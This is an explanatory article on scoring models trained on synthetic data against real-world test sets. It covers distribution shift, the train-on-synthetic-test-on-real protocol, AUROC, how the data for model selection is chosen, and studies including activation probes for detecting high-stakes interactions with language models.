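# Evaluating a model trained on synthetic data against a real-world dataset: test sets, metrics and what transfer results show

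## What is measured when a model trained on synthetic data meets real data

Synthetic data are examples generated by a program, a simulator or a generative model rather than recorded from the world. Developers train models on them when real labelled examples are scarce, private or dangerous to collect. The model still has to work on real inputs, so developers score it on a real dataset that they did not use to train it. The conclusions that score supports depend on how they divided the synthetic and real data, and on which data they looked at while they were still developing the model.

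In computer vision, people usually train on synthetic data to avoid labelling real images by hand. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class such as road, pedestrian or sky to every pixel, so somebody has to trace the objects in each training photograph. A graphics engine already has that information because it drew the scene. *ZeroDSS* (2026) cites GTA5 and SYNTHIA, two collections of rendered street scenes, as sources of exact pixel labels, but notes that the simulator fixes the layouts and class frequencies in advance.

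Few patients have any one rare childhood disease, so real images to train on are scarce. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026) compares classifiers trained to recognise such diseases from generated images alone with classifiers trained on real images, and tests both on the same held-out real images. Real data for monitoring language models is also limited, because conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm are uncommon and often private. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) therefore uses generated conversations to train probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations.

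### Training, validation and test sets

Developers normally split labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that the validation set is for monitoring progress during training and avoiding overfitting, where a model fits the training examples better than new ones. Developers also use it for model selection, which covers any choice made by comparing scores: the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training does not adjust), the checkpoint (which saved copy of the model to keep), the random seed, and the threshold above which the model raises a flag. They use the test set only after making all these choices.

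The third set is necessary because choosing the candidate with the highest validation score biases that score upward. If twenty candidates are each right 80% of the time and are scored on 100 validation examples, chance typically moves each score by about four percentage points. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the twenty will score around 87%, but it will still be right only 80% of the time on new examples.

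Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write down exactly what a test score estimates. For a model $f$, a test set $D_e$ of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a measure of error $\ell$, the test score is the average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

and the quantity of interest is the expected error

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right],$$

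the average the model would reach on an endless supply of examples from the same distribution. The first is a sound estimate of the second under three conditions. The test data must be independent of the model, so that no test example has leaked into training. They must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. And there must be enough of them.

The only requirement these conditions place on the training data is that it exclude the test examples. A model trained on rendered streets has some expected error on real streets, which we can estimate from a large enough independent sample of real streets. So the guarantee for the final test on real data still holds, at least for the distribution the test set was drawn from.

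Ordinarily, the training, validation and test examples all come from one distribution, so a candidate model that does well on the validation set can be expected to do about as well on the test set. If the developer holds out part of a synthetic dataset for validation, the score estimates the model's error on more synthetic data. Using that score to predict error on real data requires a further assumption about how the two distributions relate.

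Without an assumption about how the training data and the real data are related, a model's results on one tell us nothing about how it will do on the other. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which the inputs stay the same but every cat is now labelled a dog and every dog a cat. Studying the original data would not reveal the change. The chapter also gives a more realistic example, without names or figures, of a company that added images from a game engine to the training data of a roadside detector for self-driving cars. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

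### How synthetic and real data can differ

The roadside detector failed because its inputs changed. Two other things can change between synthetic and real data. To distinguish these changes, we use $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label, and $P_S$ and $P_R$ for the synthetic and real distributions.

In *covariate shift*, synthetic and real inputs have different distributions, $P_S(x) \neq P_R(x)$, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs that then has to do so in cartoons.

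*Label shift* means that the classes occur at different frequencies in the synthetic and real data, $P_S(y) \neq P_R(y)$, while the examples within each class look alike in both. Class frequencies differ a great deal even among real sites. In the data behind *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases in one institution's test set were malignant, against 27 of 103 at a second institution and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. The patients also differed in age, so this was not label shift alone. In synthetic data, the developer often sets the class frequencies directly, and a fifty-fifty split may not match the real data.

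The last difference is *concept shift*, where the labels change meaning, so the same input gets a different label and $P_S(y \mid x) \neq P_R(y \mid x)$. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses the simplest case, moving the cut-off above which a measured value counts as positive. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a chest X-ray pattern that radiologists labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might get the label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

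Synthetic data can differ from real data in style, class balance and labeling all at once. Suppose a developer asks a language model to write 1,000 risky conversations and 1,000 harmless ones as training data for a monitor. The text will be in the model's style. Half of the conversations will be risky, while in real traffic it might be one in a thousand. The labels will reflect what the developer asked for, not how an annotator judged each conversation, as they would with real data. The term "domain gap" covers both these differences and the loss of performance they cause.

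How much a developer can correct depends on how the synthetic and real data differ. For covariate shift, Dive into Deep Learning describes a correction that needs real inputs but no real labels. The developer trains a classifier to tell synthetic inputs from real ones, uses it to estimate the ratio $P_R(x)/P_S(x)$, and weights each training example by that ratio. The correction works only for inputs the generator could have produced. If real users write in ways that the generator never does, $P_S(x)$ is zero for those inputs and the weight is infinite. Castro and colleagues likewise note that, in medical imaging, nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data. Coverage is the share of the real distribution that lies on or near examples in the synthetic training set.

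Label shift is easier to handle, because a developer can estimate the real class frequencies from the model's predictions on unlabelled real data if the model is reasonably accurate and its typical confusions are known. A change in the meaning of the labels is harder, because a developer generally cannot detect it from unlabelled data and usually has to collect new labels.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

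The standard protocol is "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR), which Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) proposed in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*. They wanted to make artificial patient records that hospitals could share without exposing anyone, and they needed a way to check the records' quality. They couldn't judge the records by eye, because signals from an intensive care unit can look completely random to anyone without medical training. They generated the records with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces examples, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other.

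1. Split the real labelled data into a training part and a test part.
2. Fit the generator on the real training part.
3. Take the labels from the training part and have the generator produce an input to go with each.
4. Train a classifier on these synthetic inputs and their labels.
5. If a validation set is available, optionally use the classifier's performance to tune the generator.
6. Run the classifier on the inputs of the real test part, and score its predictions against the real labels.

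The real data have to be split before the generator is trained. A generator with access to all the real data could reproduce test examples almost exactly, and the classifier would then train on those copies. In step 3, the labels come from real patients, so the synthetic data have the same class frequencies as the real training data, which rules out label shift. Data from a simulator or a prompted language model may not match those frequencies.

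Much of the later disagreement starts at step 5, which is easy to overlook. In their experiment on intensive care data, Hyland and colleagues trained the GAN for 1,000 passes through the data and saved a synthetic dataset every 50, giving twenty candidates. They then used cross-validation to pick one, based on how well a classifier trained on it performed. The classifier learned only from synthetic records, but real labels had helped decide which ones. The team based the choice on only three of their seven prediction tasks because they expected other people to use the data for tasks nobody had thought of yet.

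They also describe the reverse protocol, "train on real, test on synthetic" (TRTS), in which a classifier learns from real data and is tested on the generator's output. A good score shows that the synthetic examples match their labels, but not that they are varied enough. They preferred TSTR because GANs are prone to mode collapse, where the generator repeats a few outputs, and the TRTS score does not fall accordingly. For example, if a generator of handwritten digits could draw only one perfect 0, one perfect 1 and one perfect 2, a classifier trained on real digits would get all three right, but a classifier trained on those three images would do badly on real handwriting.

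In their own experiment on small images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, a network trained and tested on real data reached an accuracy of 0.991. Training on synthetic digits and testing on real ones gave 0.975, and the reverse gave 0.988. The 0.991 is the real-trained reference, the score of the same kind of model trained on real data and tested on the same real test set. Without it, a reader could not tell whether 0.975 was close to the attainable score.

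Researchers use the name TSTR somewhat loosely. In *Synthesizing Epileptic Seizures* (2026), the test recordings always come from a real patient left out of training, but the training data combines synthetic seizures with real background brain recordings. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey that calls TSTR the most decisive evidence of usefulness, suggests a notation that removes this ambiguity. S→R means training on synthetic data and testing on real data, R+S→R means training on a mixture and testing on real data, R→R is the reference trained and tested on real data, and S→S means training and testing only on synthetic data.

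### AUROC and the two rates

Accuracy is a suitable measure for classifying digits, where the classes are about equally common. Monitors and medical tests are usually designed to detect something rare, so researchers report other measures for them. Such a classifier gives each example a score and flags those that score above a threshold the developer sets. The true positive rate is the share of positives it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives it flags.

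Suppose a monitor scores four risky conversations 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four risky conversations and one of the five harmless ones, so the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 flags the fourth risky conversation but also a second harmless one, which raises the true positive rate to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%.

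The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. According to Google's *Classification* guide for developers, the area under it equals the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. Here, the 4 risky and 5 harmless conversations form 20 pairs, and the risky conversation has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

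A model can have a high AUROC on real data even when its threshold is useless. Suppose the scores above came from synthetic conversations, and real ones score half as high, so 0.9 becomes 0.45 and 0.7 becomes 0.35. The order hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.85. But at a threshold of 0.5 the monitor now flags nothing, and both rates are zero. This is why choosing the threshold should count as part of model selection.

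Hyland and colleagues report their intensive care results in AUROC. A classifier used the first four hours of four bedside measurements in 17,693 patients to predict whether a measurement would cross a critical level in the next hour, for example whether the heart rate would exceed 100. Across the seven tasks, the classifier trained on real patients scored between 0.96 and 0.99, and the one trained on synthetic patients scored between 0.84 and 0.96. Hyland and colleagues call the loss minor in their abstract, which seems generous for some tasks. For fast breathing, the AUROC fell from 0.963 to 0.84. If we pair each patient who crossed the critical level with each who didn't, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from under 4% to 16%.

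### Testing a generator and testing a model

Those figures evaluate the generator. The classifier was trained to test whether the synthetic records carry the same information as real ones, not for use in a hospital. For that purpose, the comparison with the real-trained reference matters more than the level of either score. *SDQM* (2025), which proposes a quality measure for synthetic images in object detection, also uses TSTR this way, taking the detector's score on real images as a proxy for the quality of its training data. It describes TSTR as the established way to assess a synthetic dataset in computer vision.

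A developer who plans to deploy a model uses the same score to estimate how often the model, at its chosen threshold, will be wrong in use, rather than to judge the generator. There may be no model trained on real data to compare it with, since a shortage of real data was the reason for using synthetic data. The estimate depends on how well the test set represents the conditions of use. Castro and colleagues warn that performance on a laboratory test set often fails to represent performance on new patients, because the scanners, patients or annotators differ. *SDQM* acknowledges that its own score also depends on how well the real test images reflect deployment, and it repeats the comparison over several pairs of training and test datasets to avoid relying on one.

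A synthetic dataset can pass as a good substitute for one hospital's records even though a classifier trained on it is unfit for use at another hospital. A model trained on synthetic data can also be good enough to use even though real training data, if there had been any, would have produced a better one.

### What data to use for choosing the model

Researchers have to choose an architecture, a checkpoint and a threshold before the final score, and practice varies. Hyland and colleagues used classifier performance on real data to choose among their synthetic datasets. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* reports setting hyperparameters by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, which for the synthetic-only classifiers means synthetic images. Choosing on real labels uses up some of the scarce real data, and the result no longer shows what synthetic data can do alone. Choosing on synthetic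 data risks picking the wrong model without warning because, as *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) points out, selection that uses only synthetic data can fail to detect poor performance on real data.

Researchers disagree about what data a developer may use to choose the model, and they give three main answers. The first is to make every choice on synthetic data and keep the real data for a single final test, so that the score reflects what a developer could achieve with no real labels. The second is to choose on a real development split, meaning labelled examples from the same source as the test set but separate from it, because a developer who has such examples has good reason to use them. The third is to choose on real data from a different source, or on unlabelled real data, so that the choice draws on real data without using labels from the test source.

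## The first view: choose the model on synthetic data and use real data only for the final test

Suppose a developer wants to show that generated conversations are enough to build a monitor for a new kind of misuse that nobody has real labelled examples of. To test the method, the developer needs a problem where real labels do exist, but must not use them until the final test. If the developer uses 200 of those labels to pick the checkpoint, the score measures the combination of training on synthetic data and choosing with 200 real labels, which is a different method. People who have no real labels can't follow that method, and they can't tell from the score how well they would do without those labels.

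Choosing the model on synthetic data also leaves more real labels for the final test. If a model is right 90% of the time, chance typically moves its score by about 2.1 percentage points on 200 test examples. If half of those examples are used to choose the model, the figure rises to 3 points.

### Choosing a model as part of training it

The best-known argument for this view comes from research on domain generalization, in which a model learns from several domains and then has to work on one it has never seen. A domain is a source of examples with its own distribution, such as one simulator or one hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, complained that some papers in the field chose hyperparameters by poorly understood rules of thumb, while others didn't say how they chose them. Some might have used the test data. Readers couldn't tell whether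 a higher score came from a better algorithm or from better-informed tuning.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed treating model selection as part of the learning problem, a part at least as hard as fitting the model. The learning rate and the checkpoint affect a model's predictions just as its weights do, and the developer also sets them by looking at data. To set any of these, the developer has to assume something about how that data relates to the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its hyperparameters, and they compared three ways of choosing them.

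- *Validation on the training domains.* The developer holds back part of each training domain, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that training and test examples have similar distributions. With synthetic data, it amounts to an ordinary random validation split.
- *Leaving one domain out.* For each hyperparameter setting, the developer trains one model per training domain, each time leaving that domain out and scoring the model on it. The setting with the best average wins, and the developer retrains with it on all the domains. This assumes that the training and test domains are all draws from one distribution over domains. If the training domains are simulators, the real world has to behave like one more simulator.
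- *Validation on the test domain, or "oracle" selection.* The developer picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test distribution. This needs no assumption about how the domains are related, but it does need labels from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject oracle selection as a benchmark because the problem assumes no access to the test domain. A developer who has labels from that domain could also train on them, so it is hard to say where their use should stop. They still report oracle results for reference, but limit each algorithm to 20 validation scores, one per hyperparameter setting, each taken at the final checkpoint. They ask other researchers to label oracle results clearly and not to compare them with results obtained without an oracle.

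Their experiment used seven image collections, each divided into domains. One, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They compared nine algorithms, including plain training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average error. For each algorithm and test domain they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

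The table gives average test accuracy in per cent for plain training. For one collection, it also gives the average for invariant risk minimization (IRM), an algorithm meant to ignore cues that don't hold in every domain. The averages over six collections are calculated from the published figures.

| Data used to choose the model | Plain training, all seven collections | Plain training, without Colored MNIST | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
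|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 69.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Training domains, leaving one out | 63.8 | 68.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Most of the variation comes from Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Without it, the drop from leaving one domain out is 0.8 points instead of 3.2. The last two columns are the best evidence for the first view. On Colored MNIST, IRM beat plain training by almost 12 points when labels from the test domain guided the choice of model, but was 0.2 points behind when the choice was based on validation on the training domains. Anyone who saw only the oracle results would have credited the algorithm with a gain that depended on test-domain labels.

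Under each selection method, no algorithm averaged more than one point above plain training across the seven collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took the higher oracle scores as a sign that better selection might still improve results, and did not conclude that validation on the training domains was the right method.

### What later work found

In later comparisons, some methods outperform plain training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists an average over five collections of 72.9% for SWAD and 69.6% for plain training. SWAD looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. In results from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), all chosen on the training domains, the best of the older methods beats plain training by 61.9% to 59.8% with the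 same network. But plain training with a newer network also reaches 61.9%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of plain training, as outperforming all recent methods on the 2020 benchmark. It is therefore still hard to tell whether a gain comes from a better algorithm or from better tuning.

Many researchers now choose models using data from the training domains. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for sensor-based human activity recognition, reports that most studies in its field do so, and *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) picks checkpoints and hyperparameters this way. Some researchers still use oracle selection. *PEER pressure* (2025) tuned its hyperparameters on the test domain, "following prior works", then repeated the comparison with validation images from the training domain and with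 altered copies of such images. Its method still beat the alternatives.

On two large image collections, Yu and colleagues found that oracle selection raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points over validation on the training domains, and by less when one choice had to serve several test domains. The 2020 results show a similar gain of 1.2 points when Colored MNIST is excluded. The choice of selection data therefore changes accuracy by about a point on ordinary image collections, but by much more when the training domains share a misleading cue.

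Yu and colleagues also note that real labels can enter through pretraining, since most of these models start from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. On the Office-Home collection, retraining only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9%, while retraining all of it gave 65.5%. Much of the performance therefore came from ImageNet rather than the training domains. A developer who starts from such weights and trains on rendered images can claim to have used no real labels for the task, but the starting weights still depend on ImageNet's real labels.

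### SynthRender, a current example

Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) follow the first view in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, where they train detectors for factory parts. A detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. The 32 kinds of part include washers, screws and steel balls, and some differ only in size. The SynthRender software places 3D models of the parts in random scenes with varied lighting and surfaces. The team generated 4,000 images, using 3,200 for training and 800 for validation. They kept 508 real photographs, with 19,672 labelled objects, for testing. They used existing detectors with standard settings and judged when training had converged from the synthetic validation images.

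Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds the objects of each class without raising false alarms, averaged over the classes. In mAP@50, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A stricter version, mAP@50:95, averages the results over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. On the real photographs, the best detector reached 95.1 mAP@50 and 82.9 mAP@50:95, averaged over six training runs. It reached 98.7 mAP@50 on a public robotics benchmark and 97.9 on a benchmark of car parts. On the robotics benchmark, an earlier method had scored 96.1 with the same type of detector and the same number of images.

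Adding one real training image raised the team's score on their own test set from 95.1 to 97.1, and adding five raised it to 98.5. If a developer can label five photographs in a few minutes, a method that needs none may be of little practical interest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly concede of their own field that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them.

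Real labels influenced SynthRender's development, although the detectors never trained on them. Araya-Martinez and colleagues compared 15 rendering configurations on real test images, and the best scored 95.1. They chose the sizes of the detector and the synthetic dataset the same way, and gave the renderer the optical parameters of the camera that took the test photographs. Scores varied little between training runs and the leading configurations were a few points apart, so picking the best probably didn't inflate the 95.1 by much. But the result only shows how well a detector can do without real training images when its developers have used real labels to design the generator. To show that they didn't need those labels, they would have to fix the rendering settings first and then test on new parts and new photographs.

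### Why a random synthetic validation split ranks models poorly

The synthetic validation images could not have replaced the real ones in that comparison. The two best configurations differed only in the surfaces of the parts, which were random in one and designed by hand in the other. Each detector scored 99.3 mAP@50 on its own synthetic validation images, too close to the maximum of 100 to show a difference, but they scored 95.1 and 92.5 on real photographs.

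The stricter mAP@50:95 did rank them correctly, at 97.2 and 96.3, but that may have been luck. Each detector's validation images came from its own configuration, so the two scores came from different tests. The detector trained on hand-designed surfaces did badly on real steel balls and some other shiny parts, apparently because it had learned how the renderer draws reflections. Its validation images had the same reflections, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

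Any random split of synthetic data has this weakness, because the same textures, templates and phrases appear in both parts. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* reports that neural networks easily tell synthetic images from real ones, even though errors on the two roughly rose and fell together. Generated text also has recognisable patterns, and *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trains classifiers to identify which language model wrote a passage. Developers of language-model safeguards still rely on synthetic validation data. *Fence* (2026), for example, trains small classifiers to flag unsafe text and keeps the checkpoint that performs best on such data.

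*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly this can go when the shared cue is strong. The researchers trained models on records from three regions of the United States to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, and added a misleading feature to the data. The feature copied the true outcome but was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the test region. When they chose the model using held-back patients from the training regions, plain training gave an AUROC of 0.305 in the test region, far worse than guessing. When they chose it using a separate region where the feature was wrong half the time, the AUROC was 0.678.

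They had set up that separate region to lie between the training and test regions, so the improvement was expected. On the unaltered records, plain training did about as well in the test region as a model trained there. Choosing the model on the training regions gave 0.879, and choosing it on the separate region gave 0.871. A validation set with the same patterns as the training data does harm mainly when the model can use those patterns as a shortcut.

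A synthetic validation set is still useful for catching models that have learned nothing. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) uses one only for that, checking that its forecasting models can predict simulator data from a held-out period before testing them on real data.

### Holding out whole generators, templates or scenarios

Defenders of the first view can address the problem of shared habits without real labels by grouping the synthetic data and keeping each group entirely on one side of the split. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) do this in *Narrow Decision Models* for a model that routes court letters to the right department. They divide the themes, vocabulary, letter templates, key phrases and fictitious organisations into separate sets for training, validation, selection and testing. No item or paraphrase appears in more than one set, so memorising the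 wording of the training letters does not help the model on the others.

Suppose a developer has 600 synthetic conversations for training a monitor, 150 from each of four language models, and half of the conversations are risky. A random split might put 480 in the training set and 120 in the validation set, with about 30 of those 120 from each generator. In a split by generator, the developer trains on the 450 conversations from three generators and validates on the 150 from the fourth. Doing this four times, with a different generator held out each time, gives every conversation a score from a monitor trained without any conversations from that generator.

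Suppose the developer is choosing among three training recipes. The first produces monitors that rely on quirks specific to each generator, such as a disclaimer that one of them adds to every risky conversation. The second produces monitors that rely on what the user is requesting. The third produces monitors that rely on length, because the developer gave all four generators the same instruction to write risky conversations in more detail. The figures below are invented.

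| What the monitor relies on | Random split | Split by generator | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each generator's giveaways | 119 of 120 (99%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 55% |
| What the user asks for | 110 of 120 (92%) | 528 of 600 (88%) | 84% |
| Length | 114 of 120 (95%) | 570 of 600 (95%) | 55% |

With the random split, the developer would choose the monitor that relies on giveaways. That split would reveal a monitor that had only memorised its training conversations, but this one's cues work just as well on new conversations from the same four generators. Splitting by generator would reveal the problem, but the developer would then choose the monitor that goes by length. That monitor is no better on real conversations, because all four generators share the flaw it relies on.

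Finding a flaw common to every generator requires a different check. Antunes and colleagues train a classifier on surface features alone, such as length, and require that it predict the labels no better than chance. They also plant shortcuts to make sure the check can find them. In the example, this check would have shown that length predicted the labels. Their own split has a similar gap, because it holds out templates and themes but not a generator. A language model helped draft the raw material for all four sets, so they may all share patterns from that model.

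Related generators belong in the same group. *ALHD* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written Arabic, holds out single sources in some splits and two related sources together in others, such as its two news collections. Two versions of one language model should also be kept together, since a monitor trained on one has probably learned much of the other's style.

The score from a split by generator is also less certain than a score from 600 independent conversations would be. Suppose the monitor that attends to the user's request got 142, 138, 132 and 116 out of 150 right on the four generators. If the 600 results were independent, chance would typically move the 88% average by 1.3 points. The spread between generators puts the typical variation at nearly 4 points, which is the relevant figure for a fifth generator. Antunes and colleagues compute their confidence intervals over whole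 scenarios for the same reason.

There is little evidence so far that leaving out whole domains improves model selection. In the 2020 study it did worse than pooled validation, mostly because of Colored MNIST. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, ran a stricter test, developing a selection rule on two image collections and evaluating it on two others. The rule took the 16 best of 64 hyperparameter settings by pooled validation, then picked the one with the best combination of high and even accuracy across left-out training domains. On 14 new test domains, it beat pooled validation by an average of 0.097 points (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960), doing better on five domains and worse on nine.

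Zaveri suggests several possible reasons. The differences among the available domains may not resemble the difference between them and the new one. Each trial model also trains on one domain fewer than the final model will, so the best settings for the two may differ. And when many noisy scores are compared, the highest is partly due to luck. These reasons also apply to synthetic generators, although neither study trained on synthetic data and tested on real data. A developer has good reason to reject a monitor whose accuracy falls from 99% to 60% when one generator is missing from its training data, but a one-point lead on a left-out generator is a weak reason to prefer one monitor to another.

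## The second view: choose the model on real data from the test source

A company that wants to monitor its own chat service already has real conversations and can label a few hundred of them. On the second view, it should use some of these as a development split to choose the model and keep the rest for the final test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rejected this kind of selection for benchmarks in 2020, but a company with real labels has no reason to ignore them when deciding what to deploy.

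A small real sample can guide the choice better than a large synthetic one. Adding synthetic examples reduces the noise in a score but does not correct a flaw that all the generators share. In the invented example above, the monitor that relies on length would still beat the one that uses the user's request after a million synthetic conversations. On real conversations the two were right 55% and 84% of the time, so 50 labelled ones will rank them correctly more than 99.9% of the time if their errors are independent. The same 50 are little help in choosing between monitors that are right 84% and 83% of the time, because they would lead you to pick the worse one about 45% of the time.

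### How far a few real labels go

The closest large comparison comes from research on weak supervision, where developers label real text automatically with simple rules, such as keywords, and train on the result. The analogy with synthetic data is partial because the inputs are real and only the labels are flawed. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used five weak supervision methods to train models on eight text datasets. They chose hyperparameters and stopping points using a correctly labelled validation set, using one labelled by the same rules as the training data, or at random.

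Every method beat the rules it had learned from when the validation labels were correct. When the rules also produced the validation labels, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with random hyperparameters. If the validation set has the same mistakes as the training set, a model scores higher by reproducing them.

Performance usually levelled off at only about 30 correctly labelled examples per class, or about 200 sentences in tasks that involve finding names in text. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022) reports a similar test, using 100 validation examples instead of full sets that average over 2,500. The small sample was enough to set the method's main parameter. Most of the drop in performance came from noisier choices between checkpoints, because checkpoints from one training run are often too close in quality for 100 examples to separate them well.

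Zhu and colleagues also object to the second view on the grounds that a developer who has correct labels could train on them, not just use them to choose a model. On most of the classification datasets, a model trained directly on 10 to 20 correctly labeled examples per class beat one of the best weak-supervision methods, which had used the same examples only for selection. With fewer than five per class, the weak-supervision method did better.

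Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply in *Stronger Than You Think* that those datasets were too easy. On a task with 77 kinds of banking query and another with 31 product categories, models trained only on correct labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match models trained with rule-made labels. On a set of contract clauses, the available correct labels were too few to close the gap. Some of the models trained with rule-made labels were then trained on correct ones too. Zhu and colleagues also found this two-step method hard to beat, so the two groups disagree about the value of rule-made labels but agree on training on correct labels as well.

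### The high-stakes probe study

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, Alex McKenzie, Urja Pawar and colleagues used synthetic data to make some of their choices and real development data to make others. They call an interaction high-stakes if the context indicates that a language model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, as when someone asks a chatbot for medical or investment advice. Their probes read activations that Llama-3.3-70B already computes when it runs, so a probe needs about a millionth of the computation that a medium-sized language model would need for the same monitoring.

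To create the training data, GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and kinds of user. For each situation, it then wrote a message a user might send, varying the language, tone, length and style. Finally, it rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages whose ratings were uncertain or from 4 to 7, leaving about 8,000. In their early attempts, certain words had given away the label, so they also removed the messages with the most telling words. A classifier that uses only the words in a message labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, based on words such as "crisis" and "minor".

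The team compared six types of probe, which differ in how they combine information from the tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes). Write $a_s$ for the vector of activations at token $s$. The Mean probe gives each token a score $\theta^\top a_s$, where $\theta$ is a learned vector, and averages the scores. The Attention probe learns one vector, $\theta_v$, for scoring tokens and another, $\theta_q$, for deciding how much each token counts:

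$$f = \sum_s w_s\,\theta_v^\top a_s, \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{\theta_q^\top a_s}}{\sum_t e^{\theta_q^\top a_t}}.$$

The Softmax probe uses one vector for both purposes, so high-scoring tokens count more. The other three types use only the last token, the highest-scoring token, or the highest-scoring stretch of text.

For evaluation, the researchers took examples from six existing datasets. They again labelled the examples with GPT-4o, dropped ambiguous ones, and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples.

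| Dataset | Content | Development examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, many with harmful requests | 1,028 | 2,984 |
| ToolACE | Conversations in which a model uses software tools | 328 | 734 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' transcribed reports | 278 | 604 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 274 | 86 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | none | 540 |
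| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | none | 1,513 |

Only five of the six datasets are real, since ToolACE is synthetic. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test examples, so a probe could score well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high stakes. To check the labels, the researchers rated 20 examples from each dataset themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of the labels and with each other on 77.6%. Removing ambiguous cases also makes the test easier than real traffic.

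The probes behind the main results trained only on synthetic messages, but several other choices drew on the development splits:

| Choice | Data used to make it |
|---|---|
| Which of the model's 80 layers to read (layer 31) | Synthetic, by five-fold cross-validation |
| Checkpoint for each fine-tuned language model | Synthetic validation split |
| Type of probe (Attention) | Development splits |
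| Prompt for each prompted language model | Development splits |

The language models in the table are the baselines. The team fine-tuned some on the same synthetic messages and prompted others to judge the stakes directly, picking the best of four prompts for each. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) also uses real development data, in its case to decide when to stop training.

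### What the probes achieved

The Attention probe had a mean AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages, above 0.95 on the development splits, and about 0.916 on the six test sets. The share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from under 1% on synthetic data to about 8% on the test sets. Probes on two smaller models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.913 and 0.887. The best baseline, Llama-3.3-70B with a prompt, scored higher than the probe, though the paper gives two different test averages for it, 0.929 and 0.970.

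At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model baseline detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a language model. In one such combination, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B examined only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, and the pair did as well as the Llama model did alone on every case.

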